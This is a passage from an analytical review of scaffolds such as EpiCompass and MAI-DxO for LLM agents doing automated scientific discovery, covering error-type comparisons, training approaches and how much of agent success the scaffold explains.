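*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes EpiCompass, a scaffold that records after each experiment whether the result supports, contradicts or has no bearing on each hypothesis so far. The model then updates its confidence in each hypothesis. To form a new hypothesis, it drafts four and chooses one, partly for how well it fits the evidence and partly for how new it is. The model must review the whole record before giving its final answer.

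Yu and colleagues tested EpiCompass with three models on tasks such as discovering altered laws of physics. They gave every scaffold the same limit on experiments. On the physics tasks, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite found the correct law 46.6% of the time with ReAct and 60.9% with EpiCompass. Yu and colleagues also categorized the mistakes in 243 of Gemini's runs with each scaffold.

| Mistake | ReAct | EpiCompass |
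|---|---|---|
| Made claims that its own data did not support | 25.1% | 19.8% |
| Explored too few hypotheses | 16.9% | 14.8% |
| Kept a belief despite contrary evidence it had recognised | 15.7% | 9.5% |

The audit thus helped the agent most with evidence it already had. Narrow exploration occurred in only about five fewer runs, a difference that could be due to chance, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it remains a problem. The right remedy also depends on the task. In their analysis of ReAct's failures, unsupported claims were the most common mistake in physics, while narrow exploration was most common in a set of chemistry tasks.

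A simpler remedy is to summarise the conversation at intervals and keep only the summary. In *Failing to Explore*, six summaries raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on the hidden curve from 0.33 to 0.62. The summaries also identified parts of the range that the model had not searched, so the gain doesn't come from a shorter conversation alone.

### Training models to gather evidence

Ríos-García and colleagues argue that better scaffolds will not be enough, so developers will probably have to change how they train models. The evidence that training works is mixed. In AR-Bench, Zhou and colleagues trained Llama models on questions that had brought a player closer to the solution. Models trained to imitate these questions never found the number in the number-guessing game. Models trained to prefer good questions to bad ones did worse than models without this extra training on two of the three games.

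Later attempts have gone better. Ding and colleagues' trained model earned more on the file task, but it still always tested first unless it had probabilities to work from. Fang and colleagues' small model improved more at using the required tools than at diagnosis. These results suggest that a model can learn to make more requests, or more profitable ones, without learning when a request is worthwhile. A designer can check for this by changing the prices after training and seeing whether the model's requests change too.

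### How much does the scaffold matter?

Ríos-García and colleagues estimate that the scaffold accounts for 1.5% of the explained variance in success, compared with 41.4% for the model's reasoning ability. This seems to conflict with the results for MAI-DxO, a scaffold that raised diagnostic accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points.

The results seem to conflict mostly because the studies compared different things. Ríos-García and colleagues tested only two scaffolds, ReAct and one in which the model calls tools by filling in a structured form. These differ in how the model writes down its actions. Neither scaffold makes the model keep rival hypotheses, look for contrary evidence or consider cheaper tests, as MAI-DxO does. The 1.5% therefore shows only that the format of the actions hardly matters, which may not be true of scaffolds in general.

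A share of variance also depends on what else varies. Suppose one model succeeds 40 percentage points more often than another, and a better scaffold adds 5 points to both. The model then moves results 20 points either side of the average, and the scaffold moves them 2.5 points, so the scaffold's share is

$$\frac{2.5^2}{20^2 + 2.5^2} \approx 1.5\%.$$

A developer would still want those 5 points.

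A more elaborate scaffold, such as EpiCompass, can have a substantial effect. On the physics tasks, the three models found the correct law 37.7%, 46.6% and 66.5% of the time with ReAct, and 53.0%, 60.9% and 72.1% with EpiCompass. The scaffold accounts for about 25% of the variance among these six scores and the model for about 72%. The 25% is not directly comparable with the 1.5%, because the analysis that produced the 1.5% also included differences between tasks.

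The size of MAI-DxO's own effect is still uncertain, because it usually lowered accuracy when Tan and colleagues tested it. The favourable results for MAI-DxO, SHELDON and EpiCompass come from the teams that built them. An independent group could reduce this uncertainty by running these scaffolds and a simple loop on the same cases, with several models and equal actual spending.
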